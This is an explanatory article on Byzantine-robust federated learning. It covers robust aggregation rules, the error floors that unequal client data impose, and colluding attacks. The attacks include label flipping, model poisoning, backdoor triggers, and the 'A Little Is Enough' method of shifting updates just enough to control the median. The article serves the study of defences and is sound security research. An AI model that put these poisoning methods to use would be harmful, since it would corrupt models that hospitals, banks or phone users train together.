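# Byzantine-robust federated learning against colluding attackers on non-IID data

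## Federated learning, malicious clients and unequal data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner, known as a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only an update, which is either its new parameters or the change from the old ones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. Users' photos and typed messages would make good training data, but they are private and often large, so the training happens on the phone. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for predicting credit risk, according to Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) in *Back to the Drawing Board*. RAND's *Bilateral AI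 Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) cites medical-diagnostics pilots and a fraud-detection model at Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings.

Because clients keep their data private, nobody else can tell whether an update came from honest training. A client that may send anything at all, through fault or malice, is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. Byzantine-robust federated learning aims to train a good model even when some clients are Byzantine. This is difficult because honest clients hold different data and so send different updates, and attackers who know this can hide among them. If honest clients all sent nearly the same update, the task would be fairly easy, since any outlier would be suspect.

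### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, and it runs in rounds. A server picks some of the available clients (phones, say, that are idle, charging and on wi-fi) and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each client then makes one or more passes over its own data in small batches. For each batch $b$ it takes a step

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

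where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and $\eta$ is the step size. Client $i$ ends with parameters $w^i_{t+1}$ and returns them. The server takes a weighted average,

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, w^i_{t+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of clients in the round, $m_i$ the number of examples client $i$ holds and $m$ the total. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

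McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to recognise digits, using separate small samples, and then averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed badly when the two started from different random parameters, but it outperformed both when they started from the same ones. Federated averaging therefore starts every client from the same $w_t$ in each round. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method reached 85% accuracy in 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training needed 99,000 steps, each of which would have required a round of communication.

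Averaging puts no limit on how far one client can move the result. Suppose a client has weight $p$ and the other clients' updates average to $u$. If it sends $v$, the server gets $(1-p)u + pv$, so the client can make the result any vector $g$ by sending $v = (g - (1-p)u)/p$. With ten equally weighted clients, this is $10g - 9u$. A client that does not know $u$ cannot set the result exactly, but it can still ruin the round by sending a very large vector. Robust aggregation rules, such as taking the median instead of the average, are meant to prevent this.

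### Training without a server

In peer-to-peer federated learning there is no server. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes the usual arrangement as a graph, with clients as nodes and communication channels as edges. In each round a client trains on its own data, exchanges parameters with its neighbours and averages:

$$w^i \leftarrow \sum_{j \in N(i)} T_{ij}\, w^j .$$

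$N(i)$ contains client $i$ and the neighbours it receives information from, and the weights $T_{ij}$ add up to one. There is no single global model, though the clients' models can gradually converge on one. *SureFED* (Heydaribeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a defence built for this setting, lets the graph be directed and change over time, and treats $T_{ij}$ as the trust that client $i$ places in client $j$.

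The change affects security in two ways. First, each client sees only its neighbours' models, so its exposure depends on the share of attackers among those neighbours. Twenty attackers among a thousand clients are 2% of the network, but a client with five neighbours may have three attackers among them. Second, an honest client that has averaged in a poisoned model passes some of it on in the next round. For this reason, Heydaribeni and colleagues do not let a client use the model it shares with its neighbours to judge them.

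### What the attacker controls

A defence's robustness can be judged only against the attacker it assumes, starting with how many clients, $f$ out of $n$, are Byzantine. Heydaribeni and colleagues compromised 20 of the 50 clients, or 40%, in their main experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues found shares of 20% to 50% throughout the earlier work on attacks that lower accuracy, and they argue that such shares are unrealistic. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and break into devices at roughly $25 each, rent a large undetected botnet, or hijack a popular app. An insider at the app's maker might reach such a share more easily, but could probably control the server as well. For systems with thousands to billions of devices, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients if the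 attacker corrupts only data and 0.01% if it rewrites updates.

Their objection is weaker for small federations. When the clients are banks or hospitals, there may be only a few dozen, all taking part in every round, so each one is several per cent of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues think attacks are unlikely there too, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But a supplier whose software runs at several hospitals could still alter several clients at once. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also describes the Sybil attack, in which one party creates and runs many clients. This is easy to do in a network that admits members without vetting them. A 40% share of malicious clients is therefore a stress test when the clients are phones, but a more realistic possibility in a small or open network.

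Assumptions about what attackers know vary as much as assumptions about how many there are. The weakest attackers can tamper with some clients' data but never see the model. An attacker that has broken into a device does see it, because the server sends the current parameters to every client it selects. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the attacker can read only the data of the clients it has compromised. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger assumption that Byzantine clients know every other client's update and the aggregation rule. Few real attackers would know that much, but a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones.

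Colluding attackers share information and choose their updates together, within a round or across rounds. They can pool the data and updates of the clients they control to estimate how honest updates vary, and they can send similar updates to pass for a group of clients with similar data. A defence that looks for a single outlier is poorly suited to detecting them.

Last, the attacker chooses what to corrupt. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data and the client then trains as usual. The simplest case is label flipping. A common version, for an even number $C$ of classes numbered from 0, replaces each label $y$ with $C-1-y$, so in digit recognition every 0 becomes a 9 and every 3 becomes a 6. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update itself, for instance by adding random noise to the parameters or multiplying some of them by a large number. Model poisoning is stronger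 because the attacker can send any vector, while training on false data can produce only some updates. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients cut the accuracy of plain averaging from 83.4% to 81.4%. Model poisoning by a tenth as many clients cut it to 73.4%.

### Lower accuracy or a hidden backdoor

Untargeted attacks aim to make the model fail in general. In an experiment, the damage is visible as lower accuracy on clean test data. In deployment, a small drop can go unnoticed, because an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that 85% was possible.

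In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever an input carries a certain trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and to behave normally otherwise. The trigger can also occur naturally. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the example of an attacker making the model classify all green cars as birds. Experimenters report both main-task accuracy and backdoor accuracy. Main-task accuracy is accuracy on clean inputs, which a successful backdoor keeps high. Backdoor accuracy is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model labels as the attacker wants. Experimenters can measure it because they know the trigger, but a real defender usually doesn't.

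### Why honest updates differ

Data is independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. If a server shuffled all the data and assigned it to clients at random, each client's loss would, on average, equal the loss over the combined data. Real clients do not get their data this way. Data is non-IID when clients' datasets come from different distributions, which can differ in several ways.

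Clients may hold different proportions of each label. Photographs of kangaroos, for example, come from Australia and from zoos. Clients' inputs may differ even when the labels keep their meaning, as when two people write the same word with a different slant and stroke. Clients may also hold different amounts of data, since some people use an app far more than others. The same label can apply to different inputs, as with parked cars in winter, which are under snow only in some places. The same input can also receive different labels, as when two people attach different sentiments to the same sentence. Such labelling differences are difficult for any defence to handle, because an honest client whose users label things differently can look just like a client under a label-flipping attack.

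The effect on updates is easiest to see in a single gradient step. Write client $i$'s gradient as

$$g_i = g + b_i + e_i ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient over all clients' data, $b_i$ is the offset that comes from client $i$'s own distribution, and $e_i$ is noise from having only a finite sample. With IID data $b_i$ is zero, and the noise shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m_i}$ as the client gathers examples. With non-IID data the offset stays, however many examples the client has. Several local steps then tend to enlarge it, because each client heads towards the best model for its own data. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, warns that the shared model can end up worse than what clients would have achieved alone.

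McMahan and colleagues measured how unequal data affects training without any attacker. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one configuration of federated averaging took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when they distributed the images at random, and 229 when most clients held only two digits. But unequal data does not always slow training. When they split Shakespeare's plays by speaking role, their best configuration reached its target accuracy in 41 rounds, compared with 192 for an even random split, perhaps because a few roles have a great many lines.

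Differences in how much data clients hold seem the least harmful. *Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios* (2023) cites earlier findings that they do not hurt the model's performance. They can still cause problems for a defence that screens updates, because the noise $e_i$ is larger for a client with twenty examples than for one with two thousand, so an honest client with little data may send an update far from the others.

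### How experiments create unequal data

Most experiments divide an ordinary dataset among clients. For the two-digit version of MNIST, McMahan and colleagues sorted the images by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks. A smoother method uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. For each class, the experimenter draws one proportion per client and divides the examples accordingly. A concentration parameter, $\beta$, controls how uneven the proportions are. A small $\beta$ gives a few clients nearly all of a class, while a large one gives every client a similar share. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) attributes the method's popularity to this adjustable parameter.

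Other experiments use divisions already present in the data. Heydaribeni and colleagues gave each client the images of a single writer, an average of 101 images for MNIST and 197 for FEMNIST. The clients' data then differ mostly in handwriting style, since someone who writes digits usually writes all ten. They split CIFAR-10 randomly and evenly, so the data are IID and the CIFAR-10 results don't show how well a defence tolerates unequal data.

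These methods often change more than one property of the data at once. A Dirichlet split, for example, usually gives clients different amounts of data as well as different labels. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, found that 60.3% of the papers using label splits did not mention differences in amount, even where their own method had created them. If a paper says only that its data were "non-IID", readers cannot tell how far apart the honest updates were, which largely determines how far malicious updates can deviate without standing out.

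### An honest client that looks worse than an attacker

Suppose ten hospitals with equal weight train a model with two parameters. Parameter $a$ governs the response to a common symptom and $b$ the response to a rare one. Seven ordinary hospitals never see the rare symptom, and one specialist hospital treats all the patients who have it. The other two are attackers who have agreed to keep $a$ slightly low. The server compares each update with the per-parameter median, which is 0.95 for $a$ and 0 for $b$.

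| Hospitals | Change to $a$ | Change to $b$ | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 | 0 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| One specialist | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Two attackers | 0.7 each | 0 | 0.25 |

Suppose the server is even given the exact number of attackers, two, and discards the two most distant updates. It discards the specialist's update and the 1.4 from an ordinary hospital, and keeps both attackers' updates. The eight honest updates average 1.0 for $a$ and 0.25 for $b$. Averaging all ten updates gives 0.94 and 0.20, which is 0.08 away from the honest average. Averaging the eight that remain after filtering gives 0.875 and 0, which is 0.28 away. Filtering therefore more than triples the error compared with averaging all ten, and the model learns nothing about the rare symptom.

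Cambus and colleagues warn more generally that removing outliers can lower the quality of the model when clients' data differ. A more lenient filter would have kept the specialist, but it would also have admitted an attacker who sent the same numbers to plant a false rule about the rare symptom. The server cannot distinguish these two cases using only the ten updates. It would need its own evidence about the rare symptom, such as a reference model trained on data it trusts.

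## Robust aggregation rules and the limit set by unequal data

In the hospital example, the server had only the ten updates to work with. Most methods for Byzantine robustness keep that restriction and change how the server combines the updates. Reweighting the average is not enough, because no linear combination of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine client, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Robust aggregation rules are therefore nonlinear, which lets them limit how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. That limit depends on how much the honest updates differ from one another, and when clients have unequal data, part of the error cannot be removed.

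### Five replacements for the average

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors that the clients send, each with $d$ parameters. The coordinate-wise median treats every parameter separately and takes the middle value:

$$\hat{x}_j = \text{median}(x_{1,j}, \dots, x_{n,j}).$$

It needs no estimate of the number of attackers, though it fails once they reach half.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It sorts the $n$ values, drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest:

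$$\hat{x}_j = \frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(i),j},$$

where $x_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value of parameter $j$. The operator has to supply $f$, or at least an upper bound on it.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules. If each client has $m$ examples, the error of the trimmed mean shrinks roughly as $(f/n)/\sqrt{m} + 1/\sqrt{nm}$. The median has an additional error term of $1/m$ but needs weaker assumptions. Attackers therefore lose their influence as clients gather more examples if the data are IID, but the offsets $b_i$ remain in non-IID data, and attackers can still use them to disguise malicious updates.

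Treating parameters separately also increases the error in large models, because an attacker can shift every parameter slightly and the shifts add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives both rules an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of attackers, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of honest gradients in any direction. The best possible error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For a network with 1.3 million parameters, the extra factor $\sqrt{d}$ exceeds 1,100.

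The geometric median treats each update as a single point and finds the place with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert v - x_i \rVert .$$

Like the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median needs no value for $f$. It has no closed formula, so the server approximates it by iteration. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) used a variant, the geometric median of group averages, to make gradient descent Byzantine-tolerant.

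Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one of the updates it receives. Each update gets a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins:

$$\hat{x} = x_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{k \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 .$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours, so Krum also requires a value for $f$. Because it compares every pair of clients, its computation grows with $n^2$.

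Centred clipping keeps the average but shortens long deviations. Starting from a guess $v$ at the honest average, for which the previous round's result is a natural choice, it computes

$$\hat{x} = v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\right).$$

No client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one step. The rule doesn't take $f$ as an input, but it needs a radius $\tau$, and a good choice of $\tau$ depends on how far apart the honest updates are, which the server doesn't know.

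Limiting each round separately still leaves an opening, since attackers can push slightly in the same direction round after round, as the attack called A Little Is Enough does. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that any rule that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds is left with an error of at least the order of $(f/n)\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the noise in a client's gradient and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. They therefore combine clipping with momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients,

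$$m_i \leftarrow \lambda m_i + (1-\lambda) g_i ,$$

which smooths over about $1/(1-\lambda)$ batches. Honest noise shrinks and a steady push stands out. In the decomposition $g_i = g + b_i + e_i$, momentum reduces the noise $e_i$ but does nothing about the offset $b_i$. The defence also assumes that the same clients are Byzantine throughout. If attackers could take over different clients in every round, the lower bound would apply to all algorithms, with or without memory.

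### Fifty clients, twenty attackers

Suppose 50 clients each send one number. Thirty are honest, and their values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, spaced as in a typical normal sample. The other 20 are attackers, who all send −1000.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | −400 |
| Median (also the geometric median, in one dimension) | −0.96 |
| Trimmed mean with $f = 20$ | −1.06 |
| Krum with $f = 20$ | close to 0 |
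| One step of centred clipping, $v = 0$, $\tau = 2$ | −0.8 |

The median of the 50 values lies between the 25th and 26th lowest. The attackers hold the lowest 20 places, so the median falls between the fifth and sixth lowest honest values, which are about −1.03 and −0.89. The trimmed mean drops the 20 attackers from the bottom and 20 honest clients from the top, then averages the ten lowest honest values to get −1.06. Clipping turns each attacker's −1000 into −2, so the 20 attackers contribute −0.8 to the mean of the 50 values.

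None of these rules lets the attackers move the result to −400, but most give a result about one standard deviation of the honest clients' values from the right answer. Krum does best here because the attackers were so easy to recognise. If they all send −1.5 instead, Krum picks an honest client at about −1.36, which now has twenty attackers close to it. That client's score is about 3, compared with about 20 for a client in the middle of the honest group.

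### Robust means close on the scale of the honest spread

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turned this observation into a general definition. Write $\bar{x}_S$ for the average over a set $S$ of clients. A rule is robust to $f$ attackers with coefficient $c$ if, for any vectors and for every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\lVert \hat{x} - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le c \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 .$$

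The inequality has to hold for every $S$ because the server doesn't know which set is honest. When $S$ is the honest set, the right-hand side is $c$ times the variance of the honest updates, so the permitted error grows as those updates differ more. If the honest clients all send the same update, the rule must return exactly that update.

The coefficients depend on the ratio $r = f/(n-2f)$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists them with their numerical constants, which give the following values for 50 clients.

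| Rule | Proven coefficient $c$ | 5 attackers | 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 5.1 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | $6r(1+r)$ | 0.84 | 36 |
| Krum | $6(1+r)$ | 6.75 | 18 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | $r$ | 0.125 | 2 |

These guarantees are loose, since a coefficient of 36 permits an error of six standard deviations, far more than the example produced. They still show a real difference between the rules. The trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero as the number of attackers does, while those of the medians and Krum stay above 4.

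Let $G^2$ be an upper bound, over all model parameters, on the variance of the honest clients' gradients around their average. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues show that after $T$ rounds of gradient descent with a robust rule, the squared norm of the gradient of the average honest loss is at most $4cG^2$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$. More rounds therefore can't bring this bound below $4cG^2$.

### Two situations the server cannot tell apart

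A small example shows where the floor of $r$ comes from. Suppose 30 of 50 clients send 0 and 20 send 1. If the 20 clients that sent 1 are the attackers, the honest values are all 0 and have zero variance, so a robust rule must return 0. If the attackers are instead 20 of the clients that sent 0, the honest group consists of ten zeros and twenty ones, with a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9. The server receives the same 50 numbers in both cases, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is 4/9, which is $r = 20/10 = 2$ times the variance.

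The same reasoning explains why the honest clients must be a majority. If 25 clients send 0 and 25 send 1, either half could be the honest one. The server must be wrong in at least one of these cases, even though the honest clients agree perfectly in both. Cambus and colleagues use a general form of this argument, in which Byzantine clients can follow the protocol with invented inputs, so that the run looks like one in which every client is honest.

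An honest majority is enough for some guarantees but not for others. One strict guarantee is that the output lies in the convex hull of the honest updates, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. Cambus and colleagues point out that, with $f$ attackers among $n$ clients and $d$ model parameters, this is possible only when $f < n/(d+1)$, so a model with 1.3 million parameters would need over 1.3 million clients to withstand one attacker. They instead require the output to stay near the smallest ball that encloses all honest updates. With an honest majority, the output of one of their rules is always within $\sqrt{2}$ radii of the ball's centre, and so within about 2.4 radii of the average honest update. This holds for any distribution of data, but a single unusual honest client can make the ball very large.

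Training allows many rounds, which might seem to give the server a chance to find out who is who. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that it doesn't. For any algorithm there are client losses, with gradient variance at most $G^2$ among honest clients, that leave an excess loss of at least the order of

$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{G^2}{\mu} .$$

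An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with rare data, such as a specialist hospital. Any rule that uses only what clients send must treat the two cases alike, so a better filter can't remove the limit set by unequal data. Collecting more gradients or training for longer doesn't remove it either.

This result assumes that one number $G$ limits the disagreement everywhere, which fails even in simple problems. Take two honest clients fitting one parameter $w$ by least squares, where the first has gradient $w$ and the second always has gradient 0. The variance of their gradients is $w^2/4$, which no constant bounds. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the disagreement grow with the gradient of the average honest loss $L_H$:

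$$\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_H(w) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients. $G$ measures the disagreement that remains at the optimum, and $B$ how fast it grows away from it. The two least-squares clients satisfy the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

Under this condition, the breakdown point, the share of attackers at which no algorithm can guarantee anything, falls from one half to

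$$\frac{f}{n} = \frac{1}{2 + B^2} .$$

Below that share, every algorithm can still be forced into an excess loss of at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2+B^2)f} \cdot G^2 .$$

With $B^2 = 2$, the breakdown point is 25%. The middle fraction is 1/6 when 10% of the clients are attackers, 1 at 20%, and 6 at 24%. A server could withstand the 40% of attackers in SureFED's main experiments by aggregation alone only if $B^2$ were below 0.5.

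The proof again constructs two situations. The losses of one group of $f$ clients pull strongly towards a point $z$, those of another $f$ clients pull equally strongly towards 0, and those of the remaining $n-2f$ pull only weakly towards 0. If the first group is Byzantine, the honest optimum is 0. If the second group is Byzantine, the honest optimum lies between 0 and $z$, and is closer to $z$ the weaker the pull of the remaining clients. The server faces the same $n$ losses in both situations, so any model it returns is wrong in at least one of them. The values of $G$ and $B$ limit how weak the remaining clients' pull can be and how far $z$ can be from 0. Once the share of attackers reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, the pull can be arbitrarily weak and $z$ arbitrarily distant, so the unavoidable error is unbounded.

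Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues also tested for breakdown experimentally. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of one digit, and added between one and nine attackers who reversed the sign of their gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians all failed to converge once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients, even with the nearest-neighbour mixing described below. This result fits the theory but does not confirm the exact formula, because tight values of $G$ and $B$ are hard to obtain for this task and the team could only approximate them.

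A model with enough parameters may fit every honest client's data at once, so that all honest gradients vanish at the same optimum and $G = 0$. Karimireddy and colleagues show in the bucketing paper that training can then reach the optimum despite the attackers, provided $B^2$ stays below a limit inversely proportional to the attackers' share. As training proceeds, honest updates become more alike and an attacker's update stands out more. But when honest clients label the same input differently, no model can fit all their data, and the lower bound applies in full.

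### Mixing updates before aggregating

The basic rules do much worse than the lower bounds require. Some fail even without an attacker. If about half the clients send 1 and half send −1, the average is about 0, but both medians and Krum return 1 or −1. Skewed data cause a milder version of this problem. *Learning from History* (Karimireddy and colleagues) gives a distribution with mean 1.5 and median 1.26, and more data does not close that gap.

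Bucketing reduces the differences between honest updates before the server applies a robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, puts them into groups of $s$, averages each group and passes the averages to Krum or a median. The variance between averages of honest updates is about $s$ times smaller than between the updates themselves. But one attacker spoils a whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs can rise by a factor of $s$. With 50 clients in groups of two, 5 attackers spoil at most 5 of the 25 averages, but 20 attackers can spoil 20, so bucketing doesn't help in that case.

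In *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2020) illustrate the effect with an earlier version that draws each update up to $s$ times. With five honest messages and one malicious one, setting $s = 2$ contaminates at most two averages and reduces the variation among the clean ones from 8 to 5. They also correct for the noise within each client, because the geometric median's error grows with both that noise and the differences between clients.

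Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing with groups of two on non-IID versions of MNIST. In one test, 20 honest clients held very unequal amounts of each digit. In the other, 5 of 25 clients were attackers who all copied the same honest client.

| Test accuracy (%) | No attackers | With bucketing | Five copying attackers | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
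| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Without bucketing, the medians and Krum learned only the two or three most common digits in the first test. Bucketing closes most of the geometric median's gap to the plain average in both tests. It closes most of the coordinate-wise median's gap without attackers and about half under attack, but well under half of Krum's in either test. The plain average does well because the attackers copy an honest client, which hardly harms an average, but it would collapse under a cruder attack. Centred clipping needs little help from bucketing because it shortens unusual updates but keeps their direction, so rare data still influence the model. However, its proven guarantee holds only if at most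 10% of clients are attackers and the clipping radius is suitable.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces random groups with similar ones. The server replaces every update by the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, itself included:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{k=1}^{n-f} x_{i:k} ,$$

where $x_{i:k}$ is the $k$-th nearest update to $x_i$. It then applies an ordinary rule to the $y_i$. Every mixed update already represents most of the clients, and the result doesn't depend on a lucky shuffle. The server pays for this by computing all pairwise distances, and it again needs $f$.

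In theory, a rule with coefficient $c$ ends up with a coefficient of at most $8f(c+1)/(n-f)$. This bound goes to zero with the share of attackers, so it matches the order of the lower bound, but its constants limit the proven improvement. For Krum with 50 clients, the proven coefficient drops from 6.1 to 1.2 with one attacker, but only from 6.6 to 5.3 with four. With five attackers, the bound shows no improvement, although the rule may perform better than the bound indicates.

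Neither mixing nor pairing preserves the specialist hospital's update on the rare symptom. With ten hospitals and $f = 2$, mixing gives the specialist's update a value of 0.25, but every other hospital's eight nearest neighbours exclude the specialist. Nine of the ten mixed values are therefore 0, and the median and the trimmed mean both return 0. Pairing produces one group with a value of 1 and four with 0, so the median is again 0. Centred clipping around the median with $\tau = 1$ would let through 0.1, compared with an honest average of 0.25, but it would also let through 0.1 from an attacker who invented a rule about the rare symptom.

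### Recent attempts and what they assume

Many of these rules rely on knowing $f$, which operators seldom do. Chen and colleagues worked out the cost of a wrong estimate $\hat{f}$. Guessing too low can be disastrous. In the example with 50 clients and 20 attackers at −1000, a trimmed mean set for 15 attackers leaves five of them among the 20 values it averages, and the result is about −251. Guessing too high is safer but not free. The lowest coefficient any rule can then achieve is

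$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}} ,$$

and Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor, 84, of it. If 5 of 50 clients are attackers and the operator prepares for exactly 5, the floor is 0.125. If the operator prepares for 20 to be safe, it is 0.8, more than six times as high. With no attackers at all it would still be 0.67, while a plain average would have no error.

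*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning the clients' weights together with the model. The method is meant for small federations, such as groups of hospitals, where dropping suspected attackers and weighting everyone else equally can leave some labels underrepresented. The server minimises $\sum_i a_i L_i(w)$ over the model $w$ and the weights $a_i$, where $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss. The weights must add up to one, stay below a cap and be non-zero for only a limited number of clients. In each step, the server computes a trial model and asks clients for their loss and gradient on it. A client gains weight if its original gradient agrees with the weighted average gradient at the trial model, and loses weight in proportion to the loss it reports.

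The method takes two exchanges per step, although Parsa and colleagues report that faster convergence makes up for much of the extra communication. They tested it on MNIST with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, and highly unequal data. In a smaller run with ten clients, the weights of malicious clients stayed suppressed. Choosing how many weights may be non-zero still requires a bound on $f$. Reported losses are also doubtful evidence, since an attacker can report any number and an honest client with difficult data will report a high one.

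ProDiGy (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025, *PRODIGY*) is designed to resist collusion. Honest clients with unequal data rarely send very similar updates, so ProDiGy penalizes too much closeness as well as too much distance, whereas most distance-based rules treat closeness as a sign of honesty. It multiplies two scores for each client. The proximity score is one divided by the sum of squared distances to other clients, excluding the $f-1$ nearest and the $f$ farthest. The dissimilarity score is the standard deviation of the updates from the client and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours, divided by the length of their average. The rule drops the $f$ clients with the lowest products and averages the others, weighted by their scores.

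Ergisi and colleagues tested the rule with 10 to 100 clients, of which 10% to 30% were attackers, on FEMNIST and on CIFAR-10 with a very uneven Dirichlet split ($\beta = 0.1$). They report that it preserved accuracy where established rules failed. The server must be given $f$, and the computation grows with $n^2$, as in Krum.

In the hospital example, ProDiGy removes both attackers, but they can avoid this by making their updates slightly different. Each attacker sent 0.7 for the common symptom, so the standard deviation of their updates is zero. Both therefore score zero and drop out, while the specialist stays with a weight of about 4%. If the attackers send 0.68 and 0.72 instead, their scores rise to about 0.05. The two lowest scores are then 0.03 for the specialist and 0.04 for the ordinary hospital that sent 1.4. ProDiGy discards those two and keeps both attackers, as the simple distance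 filter did.

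## How colluding attackers stay inside the honest spread

Neither attacker in the hospital example had to send an extreme value. Attackers who agree on a modest shift can stay within the range of honest values and still do lasting damage under a robust aggregation rule.

### A shift just small enough to become the median

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) exploit the spread of honest updates in *A Little Is Enough*, an attack that researchers still use to test new defences. The attackers train honestly on their own data and pool the results. For each parameter, they estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of honest updates, then all send the same value, $\mu - z\sigma$ (or $\mu + z\sigma$, since the method assumes a symmetric normal distribution). They don't need to see anyone else's update as long as their own clients are representative.

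The size of $z$ comes from counting. To control the median, the attackers need a majority of clients at their value or beyond it. They supply $f$ of these themselves, so they need

$$q = \lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1 - f$$

honest clients who happen to lie even farther out. If honest values are normally distributed, about $(n-f)(1-\Phi(z))$ of them lie beyond $z$ standard deviations on one side, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to $q$ gives

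$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-f-q}{n-f}.$$

With 50 clients and 20 attackers, $q = 6$, the fraction is 24/30 and $z$ is about 0.84.

The 2019 preprint of *A Little Is Enough* has $(n-q)/n$ on the right-hand side instead, which gives 0.88 and a shift of about 1.17. That formula treats all 50 clients as honest. Only three or four of the 30 honest clients would lie beyond 1.17, but the attackers need six. A conference reviewer of the paper wrote the condition using only the honest clients, as above.

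The table compares the smaller shift with the crude attack at −1000, using the same 30 honest values as earlier (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

| Rule | 20 attackers at −1000 | 20 attackers at −0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −400 | −0.34 |
| Average of values between −5 and 5 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Median | −0.96 | −0.84 |
| Trimmed mean with $f = 20$ | −1.06 | −0.75 |
| Krum with $f = 20$ | close to 0 | −0.78 |

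Six honest values lie below −0.84, so the attackers' values fill places 7 to 26, including the two middle places that determine the median. The trimmed mean averages places 21 to 30, which contain six attacker values and four honest values between −0.78 and −0.47. Baruch and colleagues tested a variant that keeps the $n-2f$ values nearest the median. Here it would keep ten attacker values and return exactly −0.84. Under this attack, the median and the trimmed mean are both more than twice as far from the truth as the plain average.

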